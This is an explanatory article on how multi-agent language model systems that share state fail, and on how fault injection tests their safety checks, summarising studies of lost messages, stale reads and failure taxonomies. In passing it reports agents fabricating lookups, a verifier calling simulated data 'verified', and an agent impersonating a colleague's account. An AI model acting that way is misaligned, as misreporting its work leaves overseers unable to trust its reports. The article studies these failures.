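# How Multi-Agent Language Model Systems That Share State Fail, and How Fault Injection Tests Their Safety Checks

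## Shared state, faults and fault injection: the basic ideas

A multi-agent language model system is software in which several AI agents work on one task. Each agent is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, running in a loop in which it reads input, calls tools such as a web browser or a code compiler, reads the results and sends messages to the other agents. The usual reasons for splitting the work, according to *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), are that a single agent generates text one piece at a time, which is slow, and can process only a limited amount of text at once. The programming tools Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Cursor already run agents side by side, and Kimi Agent Swarm coordinates up to a hundred on one job.

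Shared state is anything that more than one agent reads or writes, such as files, a database, a task list or the message history. *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (Yu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes shared memory, a single pool open to every agent, from distributed memory, where each agent keeps its own notes and passes some of them on. With shared memory, agents can overwrite one another's entries or read old ones. With distributed memory, the agents' notes become inconsistent unless something synchronises them. Most real systems fall somewhere between the two.

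Multi-agent systems run on servers and networks, which sometimes fail. When that happens, a system may stop, or it may keep running and produce a wrong result or skip a safety check. A safety check is a condition that must hold before an action takes effect, such as a passed security scan or a person's approval. Engineers use fault injection to find out how a system will respond, which means they cause a chosen fault on purpose and watch what happens.

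### A planner, a worker and a checker

Suppose a company runs a web shop and has three agents update its software. The planner decides what goes into the next release and writes a task list and a version number into a memory store, a database that all three agents can read and change. The worker edits the code and calls a deployment tool, which puts a version live for customers. The checker sends the code to a scanning service that looks for security holes and, if the scan finds none, writes an approval into the store. The company's one safety rule is that no version goes live without an approval for that exact version.

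Something can go wrong wherever two parts of the system connect. A message between two agents may disappear or arrive damaged. An agent's request may reach a tool but the reply may get lost, so the worker can't tell whether version 2.4 is live. The agents also depend on a model endpoint, the server that runs the language model. It usually belongs to another company, and it may be slow, reject a request or stop partway through an answer. An agent's write to the memory store may never arrive, or a read may return an old value.

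The checker reaches the scanning service over the same sort of connection that the worker uses for the deployment tool, so the safety check can break in the same ways as the work it guards.

### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineering, the branch of computing that deals with systems people have to rely on, distinguishes between failures, errors and faults, words that are interchangeable in everyday speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from the correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

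Suppose the planner changes the release from version 2.3 to 2.4, but its message to the worker is lost. The lost message is the fault. The error is the outdated version number in the worker's context, the running text from which its model generates everything it does. If the worker then deploys 2.3, the system has failed. Many errors do no harm, because nothing uses the wrong value or something overwrites it in time. If the worker had checked the version number in the store before deploying, nobody would have noticed the lost message.

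Whether an event is called a fault or a failure also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. When a component fails, that is a fault for the larger system that contains it. An outage of the scanning service is a failure for its operators and a fault for the company that wants to release its web shop.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies the three terms to agents and adds notation that helps with safety checks. It describes a task as S = (G, I, A, B), where G is the goal, a condition on the final state; I is a set of invariants, conditions that must hold wherever they apply; A is the set of authorised actions; and B is the budget. A run completes the task if G holds at the end. *Policy-compliant* completion also requires every action to belong to A and the invariants to hold. If the specification permits it, a run can also terminate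 safely without reaching G, by abstaining or by handing the matter to a person.

In the web shop, G is "version 2.4 is live" and the approval rule is an invariant. A run that puts 2.4 live without a scan meets G but is still a failure. A test that checks only the final state would count that run as a success.

In recent work on agents, a failure is *silent* if no error, rejection or stop signaled it when the fault occurred. In the older vocabulary of Avižienis and colleagues, this is roughly an "unsignaled failure", and a "silent failure" is one in which the system delivers nothing at all. The two senses are nearly opposite in practice, because a planner that sends no messages for an hour is silent in the older sense but easy to notice.

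### The kinds of fault

Engineers sort faults by how they appear to the rest of the system.

| Kind of fault | What happens | In the web shop |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | A component stops and does nothing more | The worker's process dies after building version 2.4 and before deploying it |
| Omission | A message or reply never arrives | The planner's message about version 2.4 disappears on its way to the worker |
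| Delay | Something arrives late | The scan result comes in after the checker's time limit has run out |
| Duplication | Something arrives more than once | The deployment tool receives the same request twice |
| Reordering | Messages arrive in a different order from the one in which the sender sent them | "Cancel 2.4" reaches the worker before "release 2.4" |
| Corruption | The content arrives changed or incomplete | The list of files to scan arrives without its last ten lines |
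| Partition | A break in communication leaves groups that can talk only among themselves | The planner and the worker still exchange messages, but neither can reach the checker |
| Byzantine fault | A participant may send anything at all, including different things to different peers | The checker reports "approved" to the worker and "rejected" to the planner |

An agent waiting for a message can't easily make these distinctions. A worker that hears nothing from the checker may be facing a crash, a lost message, a slow network or a partition, but in each case it sees only that its time limit has expired. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than 29,000 runs of agent systems, observed timeouts after lost network packets, irregular delays, a temporary partition and a reset connection. This ambiguity is a problem because the worker should ask again if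 a message was lost, but asking again when the message is only delayed produces a duplicate.

Byzantine faults are the widest class because they include any kind of faulty behavior. Designing for them requires more redundancy, such as several checkers that vote, and Avižienis and colleagues warn that the extra mechanisms can make the whole system less dependable.

### Old copies, repeated actions and absent checks

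Shared state can cause problems even when no part of the system is broken. In a *stale read*, an agent acts on a value that has changed since the agent read it. For example, the worker reads "release 2.3" in the store, the planner changes the entry to 2.4 while the worker's model is still composing the deployment request, and the worker releases 2.3. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, constructs a similar case in which an agent books a flight for 14 June although the traveller has just moved the trip to the 21st, and points out that no layer of the software has malfunctioned.

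Agents are prone to this because a value they have read stays unchanged in their context, as Lyu and colleagues explain. The model treats that value as current in every later step until the agent reads the store again or receives a message about the change.

A *lost update* is a write that disappears because another agent overwrote it from an older copy. For example, the planner and the worker both load a task list with five entries. The planner adds a sixth, a safety check that reads "scan the new payment page", and saves the list. The worker then ticks off an entry in its own five-entry copy and saves that, which erases the safety check.

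An operation is *idempotent* if running it several times has the same effect as running it once. Setting the live version to 2.4 is idempotent, but e-mailing customers about the new version is not. Lyu and colleagues use this property to distinguish two kinds of write. A blind write replaces whatever was there, so repeating it is harmless. A read-modify-write builds on what was there, so if an agent adds an entry to a list and then repeats the write, the list contains the entry twice. Idempotence is the most important property for an agent deciding whether to retry after receiving no reply.

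When a check cannot run, a system that *fails open* lets the action proceed, and one that *fails closed* blocks it. If the scanning service is down, a web shop that fails open puts version 2.4 live without a scan, and one that fails closed keeps version 2.3 until the service returns. Failing closed is probably the right choice for a security scan, but Wang and colleagues note that stopping can preserve safety and block completion at the same time. If version 2.4 fixes a hole that attackers are already using, every hour of waiting also does damage. Somebody has to decide in advance whether each check should fail open or closed. Avižienis and colleagues give the general design rule that mechanisms protecting a system against faults need protection against faults themselves.

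### What language model agents change

Most of this vocabulary is decades old, and Khan says the anomalies he studies are classical ones in a new setting. The setting is new largely because of the language model.

Ordinary programs exchange structured messages. If a field is missing, the receiving program usually cannot process the message and raises an error. Agents often write to each other in plain language, and a language model can interpret almost any text. Suppose the planner sends "Release 2.4, but only to the test server" and the second half is lost. The receiver gets "Release 2.4", which is still a complete instruction but has a different meaning. Zhou and colleagues call such messages processable, meaning that the receiver can read and act on them even though the content is incomplete, outdated or wrong.

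The message corruption that gets through tends to arise in the software that assembles, queues and hands over the messages, so random damage on the network is not the main concern. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted network packets directly, they recorded no case in which an agent accepted altered content as a result. Stored data has a related weakness, which Wang and colleagues describe as state that is partly semantic. A conventional integrity check can confirm that an entry in the store is exactly what the planner wrote, but not whether the planner was right.

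Agent operations also take longer than database transactions. Khan models each agent operation as a read phase, a generation phase and a write phase. A database transaction typically moves from reading to writing in milliseconds, and the database can lock the data in the meantime or recheck it with little computation. An agent's generation phase lasts seconds to minutes, while the rest of the system keeps running.

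Lyu and colleagues recorded a failure that this caused on a live cluster, a group of machines that run a company's services. A repair agent had to find and fix every service that was running a faulty software image, and a release agent had to prepare a trial copy of one of those services. The repair agent listed the services to fix before the copy existed. The release agent read the faulty image shortly before the repair and built the copy from it, so the repair missed the copy. Both agents reported success, but the faulty copy remained, ready to receive customer traffic at the next release. The copy would have been sound if the agents had worked one after the other, in either order. A person reading either agent's log alone would not find a mistake.

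An agent may behave differently when it receives the same input again. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave 19 tasks repeatedly to agents built on six models and compared the 1,140 runs. The agents mostly chose the same tools in the same order, with an average consistency score of 0.87. The arguments they passed to those tools, meaning the content of each request, varied more, with a score of 0.69.

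When a conventional program retries a request, it sends the identical request, often with a key attached, and the receiving service discards the second copy. Wang and colleagues observe that an agent's model writes the request afresh, so a key that the software derives from the original text may no longer match. In the web shop, the worker asks the mail tool to announce version 2.4, receives no confirmation and asks again in slightly different words. The mail tool treats the requests as two different announcements and sends both. Restoring the worker to an earlier state does not help, because customers already have the e-mails.

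Variation also makes cause and effect harder to establish. If the worker releases the wrong version after a stale read, the stale read may not be the cause, because the model might have written the same request with a fresh value. Khan's formal model avoids this difficulty by assuming that inputs determine each output, which he concedes does not hold in deployment. Fault injection addresses the difficulty by comparing repeated runs with and without the fault.

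### Causing faults on purpose

To run a fault-injection test, the tester first chooses an injection point, the place where the fault enters the system. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents llmmas-otel, a tool that offers several injection points. When one agent sends a message to another, the tool can delay it, drop it or cut it short. It can also discard the message on the receiving side, and it can insert a delay or raise a network error at the call to the language model. The tester can restrict the fault to a particular agent, channel or phase of the work. In the web shop, the interesting injection point would be the connection between the checker and the scanning service.

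The next step is a clean run, in which the system does the same task with the same instruments but no injected fault. The instruments have to stay in place because they might themselves affect the system. Zhou and colleagues put an interceptor between sender and receiver, and in clean runs it passes on every message unchanged.

The tester then repeats the run with the fault and confirms that the fault happened, because a run can end before it reaches the injection point. In their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues scheduled a fault in 16,200 runs and left out of the analysis the 318 that never received it. Counting those runs would have credited the system with surviving faults that never occurred.

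The last step is to compare the clean run with the faulted run. Tasks that fail in the clean run reveal little about the fault, so the informative cases are those that succeed in the clean run and fail with the fault. Because agents vary from run to run, one pair of runs proves very little. Zhou and colleagues ran each combination three times, which is still not many. To test a safety check, the tester must also look beyond the final result and see whether 2.4 went live while the scanning service was cut off and, if so, whether there was an approval for it. This shows how the system behaves during an outage, but estimating how often the scanning service goes down in real life requires incident records.

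Fault injection comes from hardware testing. According to Zhou and colleagues, early techniques imitated hardware faults in a computer's processor and memory without special equipment, and later tools imitated faults in network traffic and in messages between web services. Chaos engineering, which Netflix pioneered, applied the idea to large systems in live operation. Its manifesto, *Principles of Chaos Engineering* (last updated in 2019), describes experiments in which engineers define a measurable normal state, assume that it will persist, introduce events such as crashed servers or severed connections, and look for a difference between a control group and an experimental group. The first typical weakness it lists is improper fallback settings for when a service is unavailable. A check that fails open by accident is an example.

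Owotogbe's 2025 paper *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Through Chaos Engineering* proposes applying this practice to systems of language model agents. The paper is a plan for a doctoral project, which aims to collect the ways such systems fail, build a framework that simulates agent failures and communication delays, and test it with the consulting firm Deloitte. The only result reported so far is a review of the literature on chaos engineering, and Owotogbe expects to finish in December 2028. Other projects are further along. Zhou and colleagues mention AgentChaos, which injects faults by altering the model endpoint's replies, and MAS-FIRE, whose catalogue of faults includes faults in the communication between agents.

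## What records of real failures show

To study failures that occur without fault injection, researchers read traces, which are full logs of what each agent read, wrote and did during a run. They also read the reports developers file when their software malfunctions.

### A list of symptoms

In 2025, Cemri and colleagues published the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). With six expert annotators, they examined seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks and identified 14 failure modes in three groups. Specification issues include disobeying the task description, repeating steps and losing the conversation history. Inter-agent misalignment includes drifting away from the task and failing to ask for clarification. Task verification covers stopping too early and checking the result badly or not at all.

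The annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect), so different people can apply the labels consistently. However, the labels describe symptoms rather than causes. When Wang and colleagues applied them to 95 failed runs, "incorrect verification" fitted 44, and those 44 had five kinds of origin. In 16 of them an agent had made a wrong decision, in another 16 an agent had invented something, and in six the task had become garbled in a handoff. The rest began with misread observations or defective instructions. If the checker in the web shop approves a version with a security hole, the label is the same whether the checker misread the scan or received the wrong version to scan, although the two faults need different repairs.

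MAST also reflects the systems it came from. Its traces date from spring 2025 or earlier, so the models in them are at least a year and a half old, and the failure modes may occur in different proportions in current agents. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that those systems shared a workspace and an orchestrator, the component that assigns work to the agents. Three of the modes (lost conversation history, conversation resets and repeated steps) require such a shared process, so they do not arise when each agent holds its own context.

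*S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) appears to miscite Cemri and colleagues in saying that consistency errors account for 23 to 31% of failures in LangGraph, a framework for building agent systems. MAST has no category for consistency errors, and LangGraph is not one of the seven frameworks they studied: AG2, MetaGPT, ChatDev, HyperAgent, AppWorld, Magentic-One and OpenManus. The figure is therefore not reliable evidence of how common stale reads or lost updates are.

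### What developers report about shared state

Better evidence on shared state comes from GitHub, where most open-source projects publish their code and users report problems as "issues". Ur Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, collected 22,848 closed issues from 21 projects, including AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. Each project had at least ten contributors, 100 closed issues and 3,000 stars, which users give to projects they like. Most of the issues had nothing to do with agents working together, so the researchers used a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to pick out 2,335 that might. The first author checked those by hand and kept 944.

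The first author derived the categories from the issues through open coding, giving each issue a short description, then grouping similar descriptions into types and types into categories. The largest category was orchestration and execution, with 22.0% of issues, which includes faulty handoffs and agents that run in the wrong order. Memory and state management came second with 14.7%, or about 139 issues, and its share rises to about 17% when requests for new features are excluded from the total.

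Ur Rehman and colleagues divided the memory and state issues into six types. Context loss was the most common, with 42 issues, followed by state inconsistency, with 36.

| Type | What goes wrong | A reported example |
|---|---|---|
| Context loss | Agents lose access to context that the system had already established | In Agno, a team's shared context disappeared whenever the next agent took over |
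| State inconsistency | Agents see different versions of the state or miss each other's updates | In Adk-python, the second agent often could not see items that the previous agent had stored |
| State persistence failure | The system does not set up or preserve the state of a session | In Agno, a team's session state did not exist if the developer supplied a session identifier |
| Retrieval failure | The state exists, but an agent cannot get at it | In Flowise, a sequence of agents randomly failed to retrieve saved checkpoints |
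| Context overflow | Agents accumulate more text than the model can take in | In AgentScope, one agent had to store information from several others, which made its input too long |
| State loss | The system overwrites, drops or fails to merge updates | In Adk-python, contributions from agents running in parallel were missing from the final state |

State inconsistency includes stale reads, and state loss includes lost updates. The Adk-python case in the last row resembles the erased safety check in the web shop's task list.

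The 14.7% leaves out some problems with shared state. Ur Rehman and colleagues classify "concurrency issues" under orchestration. In these, the system mishandles shared state while agents run in parallel. Orchestration also includes a second type called context loss, in which instructions do not reach the next agent. In one such case, agents kept working on example.com instead of the domain the user had specified. Communication between agents is a separate category with 2.6% of the issues, and only six of those concerned connection problems.

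The researchers report a kappa of 0.82 for a trial of the filter, in which two of them separately decided which of 500 issues involved multiple agents. It does not measure the reliability of the categories behind these percentages, which one person coded and the others reviewed. The trial also reveals a weakness in the filter. The two researchers settled on 102 relevant issues and DeepSeek-R1 flagged 110, with 48 disagreements, which means that the model missed 20 of the 102. In the full collection, the first author reviewed only the issues the model had flagged, so any it missed were left out. About 20% of the trial issues were relevant, but only 4% of the full collection passed both filters, so the 944 issues are probably a narrow selection.

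Even with a perfect filter, these shares would not be failure rates, because an issue tracker records complaints but not how many runs succeeded. Thirty-six issues about inconsistent state could come from 36 rare accidents or from a few bugs that affect thousands of people, most of whom never file a report. The shares also depend on which projects are included, since Adk-python and Agno alone supplied 268 of the 944 issues. Companies that run agents on their own servers may never report their incidents publicly.

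Reports also overrepresent failures that people notice, such as crashes. A developer whose worker deployed an old version that happened to work has no reason to complain. The small number of reported connection problems is therefore weak evidence that lost messages are rare, since lost messages may often lead to results that look fine.

### Where errors enter a run

Traces give more detail because they contain the steps that led to a failure. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs. Of these, 88 came from Who&When, a public collection of runs in which teams of agents failed to answer questions, and seven came from the traces behind MAST. For each run, they looked for the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. Faults here include both wrong decisions by a model and broken tools.

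Faults entered early in the Who&When runs, at a median of 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible a median of 5.5 steps later. People had already labeled the "decisive" mistake in each run, but Wang and colleagues found an earlier origin in 37 of the 88 runs, usually a plan or fact sheet that already contained the wrong assumption.

In 42% of the 95 runs, the fault was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as a lookup it had never performed. Faults in tools, interfaces and external systems started the failure in only eight runs. Handoffs caused trouble in one system, CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a team of experts for each question. In ten runs, the manager gave its team a garbled description of the task or a description of a different task, so the team worked on the wrong question from the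 start.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trace contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the run failed, and in 32 of those the evidence was there when the fault entered. Agents acted on it in seven runs. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on anyway. For example, one verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

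Something flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%), usually the agent at fault or its orchestrator, and less often a tool, a verifier or another agent. The system typically responded by retrying or making a new plan. The new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the same loop came back in a different form. Four responses removed part of the bad state, and none removed all of it.

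That result is less bad than it sounds, because Wang and colleagues selected runs that had failed and then followed a fault that had contributed to the failure. If an agent had noticed and fixed the fault in time, the run might have succeeded and been left out of the sample, or the researchers would have followed a different fault. In 11 runs, the human label marked an earlier step than the origin that Wang and colleagues chose, and in most of these the marked step was a real error that the agents later fixed. The sample therefore cannot be used to estimate the share of detected errors that agents repair. It also excludes successful runs, which may contain plenty of ignored evidence too.

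A separate instance of Claude, Anthropic's language model, annotated each trace by filling in a 38-field record, following about four pages of written instructions. There is no measure of its agreement with human annotators on these records. The nearest substitute is a comparison with the human labels in Who&When, which were within one step of the origin Claude marked in 59% of the runs, although Claude and the human annotators were answering slightly different questions. Wang and colleagues expect human review to change some of the fault-type labels, so the split between wrong decisions and inventions is approximate.

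The same caution applies to their estimates of what would have helped. They judged that an independent checker reading the unused evidence could have caught the fault in 74% of the runs. Restoring the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 runs. This is because in 56 runs the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, which the restored agent would have followed again. Nobody has rerun these tasks with the proposed safeguards.

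### Answers that no agent gave

One finding does not depend on Claude's judgment. Wang and colleagues repeatedly saw the same failure in runs of Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator directs a web surfer, a coder and other agents. The orchestrator sent a request to its model, the provider's content filter rejected it, and the orchestrator crashed. The script managing the experiment then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

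A simple text search found the crash in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in Who&When, and 25 of them ended with such an answer. In 21 of those 25 runs, the human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator, most often the web surfer. Their labels may be partly right, since a run can contain an earlier mistake as well as a crash. But anyone using the labels to decide what to fix would work on the web surfer and leave the script unfixed.

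Testers deliberately inject rejected requests at the model endpoint, but this one occurred in normal operation. The safety check in the web shop could fail in a similar way. If the checker's model rejected a request and the surrounding software filled in "approved" by default, version 2.4 would go live though no agent had approved it.

The rejected requests left error messages that the text search could find, but other failures may not. A lost message may leave nothing in the receiver's log, and after a stale read the log shows the value that the agent read but not necessarily that someone changed it a moment later. Symptoms can also suggest the wrong cause. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent its remaining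 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Someone who saw only the waiting could reasonably guess that a message had been lost, whereas a tester who drops a message on purpose knows that it was.

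## Messages that are lost, late or incomplete

Zhou and colleagues ran small teams of agents and deliberately dropped, delayed or damaged a message in most runs. They knew of no earlier study devoted to such faults. In the main experiment, 80.2% of the faults that took effect ended in a failed task. How serious that is depends on how they connected the agents and what they counted as success.

### From the network to the task

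The study follows each fault through four stages. The *source* is the original disturbance, such as an overloaded connection. The *symptom* is what the receiving agent sees, such as a late message. The *consequence* is the resulting change in the agents' behavior, and the *outcome* is the success or failure of the task. In the web shop, an overloaded connection might delay the scan result until the checker's time limit expires. The checker then reports that it has no result, the planner postpones the release, and customers don't get version 2.4 that day.

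Zhou and colleagues disturbed the network itself in 3,600 runs to find out which sources lead to which symptoms. In 36.0% of the runs, the agents saw none of the symptoms on the researchers' list. A fixed delay led to a late message in 58.3% of cases and to a timeout in the other 41.7%. Agents consistently received a duplicate message when a sender retried its request, but not when network packets were duplicated.

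A tester who disturbs the network therefore can't be sure which symptom will follow. In the main experiment, Zhou and colleagues bypassed the network and created the symptoms directly.

### The design of the main experiment

The 100 tasks come from five collections. Three use simulated websites from the WebArena benchmark: Shopping, Admin (the administration pages of a site) and Reddit (a discussion forum). The other two are SWE-bench, which has real bugs from software projects, and TheAgentCompany, which has office work in a simulated firm. Every task ran with each of three models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B.

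Every task also ran in three topologies, all built with the framework AutoGen:

- In *Sequential*, a Planner sends a request to a Worker. The Worker does the task and sends its evidence to a Verifier, which passes it on to a Decision agent for the final answer.
- In *Hierarchical*, a Supervisor delegates the task to the Worker, gets the evidence back, verifies it and decides.
- *Flat* is the Sequential chain with one extra connection, which takes the Worker's evidence straight to the Decision agent.

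Faults can occur in three kinds of message. A request, such as "release 2.4" in the web shop, tells an agent or a tool what to do. An observation, such as the output of the worker's build tool, brings back a result from a tool or a website. An evidence handoff, such as the report that the checker bases its approval on, passes finished results to the agent that verifies them or decides. Zhou and colleagues did not inject faults into the first message, because without it the agents might never start working together.

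The interceptor between sender and receiver can withhold a message, delay it, deliver it twice, replace it with an older one or change its content. It does not directly alter the agents' reasoning, their tools or their traffic with the model endpoint. The software then compares the original message with what arrived to confirm that the fault took effect.

The main experiment has one clean condition and six fault conditions. One fault is a lost request. The other five affect the evidence handoff, which can be lost, miss its deadline, arrive with some content missing (*partial content*), arrive with altered content (*corruption*) or be replaced by an older message (*stale replay*). With 100 tasks, three models, three topologies and three repetitions, the seven conditions total 18,900 runs. A fault was scheduled in 16,200 of these runs and occurred in 15,882. Another 5,400 runs tested lost and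 corrupted observations.

Of the 15,882 faults, 89.4% had a recorded consequence, and the task still succeeded in 1,457 of the runs with a consequence. Some of the failed tasks would have failed without a fault too, but this explains little of the high failure rate. Among the Sequential and Hierarchical runs whose fault-free counterpart had succeeded, between 96.5% and 97.2% failed with the fault.

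### Failures without a warning

About two thirds of the failures (8,335 runs) have records complete enough to tell whether the failure was silent. Of these, 20.7% were silent, but the share varies widely depending on the fault.

| Fault | What the receiver gets | Silent share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Partial content | A readable message without some of the required content | 76.2% |
| Corruption | A readable message with altered content | 26.3% |
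| Stale replay | An older message | 10.0% |
| Lost request | Nothing | 2.3% |
| Lost evidence handoff | Nothing | 0% |
| Missed deadline | Nothing in time | 0% |

Partial content accounts for 69.6% of the silent failures. In one Reddit run, the Worker's evidence reached the Verifier with three expected fields missing. Nothing else was wrong with the message, and the Verifier accepted it.

The overall figure of 20.7% depends on the mix of faults the researchers chose, and the mix in real systems may be quite different. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, collected failure reports from the GitHub pages of 1,774 servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting the two. Explicit error messages made up 71.2% of the failures, wrong or unusable content without an error message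 19.1%, and late or missing replies 9.7%. These are replies from tools rather than messages between agents, and people are more likely to report an error message than a wrong result that looks fine. Still, a test that gives every fault the same number of runs doesn't reproduce the proportions found in real use.

### The end-to-end principle

The difference between partial content and a lost handoff follows from an old rule of network design. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, explain the rule with a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B. The network can check that every packet arrives undamaged, but the disk at A may misread the file, or a program may make a mistake while copying it within memory. The network would then deliver the wrong data undamaged. The file transfer program therefore has to compare the finished copy at B with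 the original, however reliable the network is. Checks inside the network can save time by catching some damage early, but they can't replace that comparison.

The end-to-end principle is that only the application at the two ends of a connection can completely carry out a function that requires knowledge of the application. Saltzer and colleagues report that programmers at MIT relied on the network to detect damaged data instead. The network checked data on every hop between gateways, the computers that connect one local network to another, but not while the data sat inside a gateway. One gateway developed a fault that swapped two neighbouring bytes about once in every million bytes. Over time, it damaged source files of an operating system, and the owners had to repair them by hand from old printouts.

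A receiver can detect a lost handoff without knowing anything about the task, because a timer can show that an expected message has not arrived. An incomplete message that arrives on time passes both the timer and any format check. Only a program or agent that knows which fields the task requires can detect that some are missing.

This also means that the 0% for lost handoffs holds only where the receiver expects a message. Suppose the checker in the web shop wrote to the worker only when a scan found a security hole. If that warning got lost, the worker would see the same thing as after a clean scan. The failure would be as silent as one caused by partial content, and more dangerous.

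The receiving agent's language model is not very good at checking incoming messages for faults. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, injected faults into the tool replies of single agents, using six models and 24 tasks. The agents treated the reply as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error message, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible but wrong value. Even the lower figure overstates a little how well they detected faults, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of the trials in which the tool call had succeeded normally. Kraishan also tried adding a line to the prompt that asked the agent to check after every tool call whether the result was what it expected. This made no measurable difference, although it was tested with only two closely related models.

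A few lines of ordinary code at the receiving end would detect missing fields more dependably, because a program that looks for a field either finds it or doesn't. Somebody has to list the required fields for each kind of handoff, though. The code also can't verify that what a field contains is true, so it offers less protection against corruption.

Agents produce partial content themselves, so a better network would not get rid of it. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) examines a system in which an orchestrator hands programming work to a sub-agent. The sub-agent sees only the files in the workspace and what the orchestrator writes to it, and the orchestrator doesn't have to copy the specification word for word. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the orchestrator had a required field name but never passed it on. In the compliance review tasks, where most of the losses occurred, the affected builds scored 0.18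 on average and the others 0.44. The true share of affected builds is probably higher, because the count leaves out details that the orchestrator passed on too late.

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) studies handoffs that lose a restriction. It tests, among other things, whether a shorter summary drops fields or turns a stop into a caveat. In the web shop, "do not release 2.4 before the scan" might reach the worker as "the scan of 2.4 is still outstanding". That message would pass every network check and a check for empty fields.

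### Lost observations and lost handoffs

Whether a lost message does lasting harm depends on whether the agents can get the information another way. The Admin tasks show this most clearly. For each model, Zhou and colleagues took the runs that had succeeded without a fault and compared the effects of losing a request, an observation or a handoff. The table gives the percentage of tasks that still succeeded.

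| Model | Topology | Lost request | Lost observation | Lost handoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Sequential | 90.7 | 72.2 | 0.0 |
| | Hierarchical | 94.6 | 62.5 | 0.0 |
| | Flat | 87.0 | 75.9 | 94.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Sequential | 72.4 | 75.9 | 0.0 |
| | Hierarchical | 75.0 | 75.0 | 0.0 |
| | Flat | 75.0 | 78.6 | 96.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Sequential | 56.2 | 35.4 | 0.0 |
| | Hierarchical | 55.1 | 34.7 | 0.0 |
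| | Flat | 55.1 | 34.7 | 100.0 |

In Admin, the Worker gathers information in a loop, opening a page, reading a table, then opening another page. If one table is lost on the way to the Worker, the loop continues and may bring in another. Zhou and colleagues checked this in the traces of 110 DeepSeek runs with the Sequential and Hierarchical topologies. The Worker received a table after the lost observation in 82 runs, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed. The loop also keeps sending new requests, which is probably why lost requests did limited damage.

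The handoff comes after the loop has ended. None of the 110 runs contained another tool call after a lost handoff, so nothing could replace the missing evidence. Every model had a success rate of zero in Sequential and Hierarchical. In Flat, the Decision agent still had the copy it received directly from the Worker.

On Reddit, SWE-bench and TheAgentCompany, every run that lost a request or an observation failed, and the traces show no later step in which an agent fetched the information again. Runs elsewhere recovered because a loop let the agents fetch it again. A loop that repeats the request after a lost handoff would presumably help in these three settings too.

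The table does not allow a fair comparison of how the two Qwen models cope with lost observations, because each model's rows cover only the tasks that model had solved without a fault. The larger model succeeded about 35% of the time and the smaller one 75% or more, but the larger model may have been working on a different and harder set of tasks.

An independent experiment supports the idea that recovery depends on access to the original information. In *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave maths problems to a chain of four agents, in which each later agent saw only the previous agent's output. They planted a wrong value in the first agent's output. With Qwen3-14B, accuracy fell to 37% of its fault-free level, but only to 69% when the three later agents could also read the original problem. With two other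 models, access to the problem raised this figure from 29% to 71% and from 23% to 71%. A fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B, did so badly without the fault that adding it made no detectable difference.

Bu and colleagues also ruled out prompt length as the cause of the benefit, which disappeared when they replaced every word of the problem with a blank. Passing on the whole message history was a poor substitute for the problem, because the history also contained the wrong value. The fault they injected was a false statement rather than a lost message, and with two of the models, access to the problem helped the healthy chain about as much as the faulty one. Even so, both experiments suggest that an agent with access to the source can repair damage that an agent at the end of a chain has to accept.

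### What the extra path proves

Across all faults in the main experiment, 53.0% of tasks succeeded with the Flat topology, 3.3% with Sequential and 3.2% with Hierarchical. The 80.2% failure rate is in effect the average of the three topologies' failure rates. It would have been about 47% if every team had had the extra path, and about 97% if none had.

Nearly all of Flat's advantage over Sequential comes from faults at the handoff. When the handoff was lost, switching from Sequential to Flat turned 584 failures into successes and no successes into failures, a gain of 66.5 percentage points. For corrupted handoffs, the gain was about 42 points. For faults in requests and observations, the two topologies differed by less than one point, because Flat's extra path begins after the Worker has produced its evidence, and neither path has anything to deliver if the Worker never got the request.

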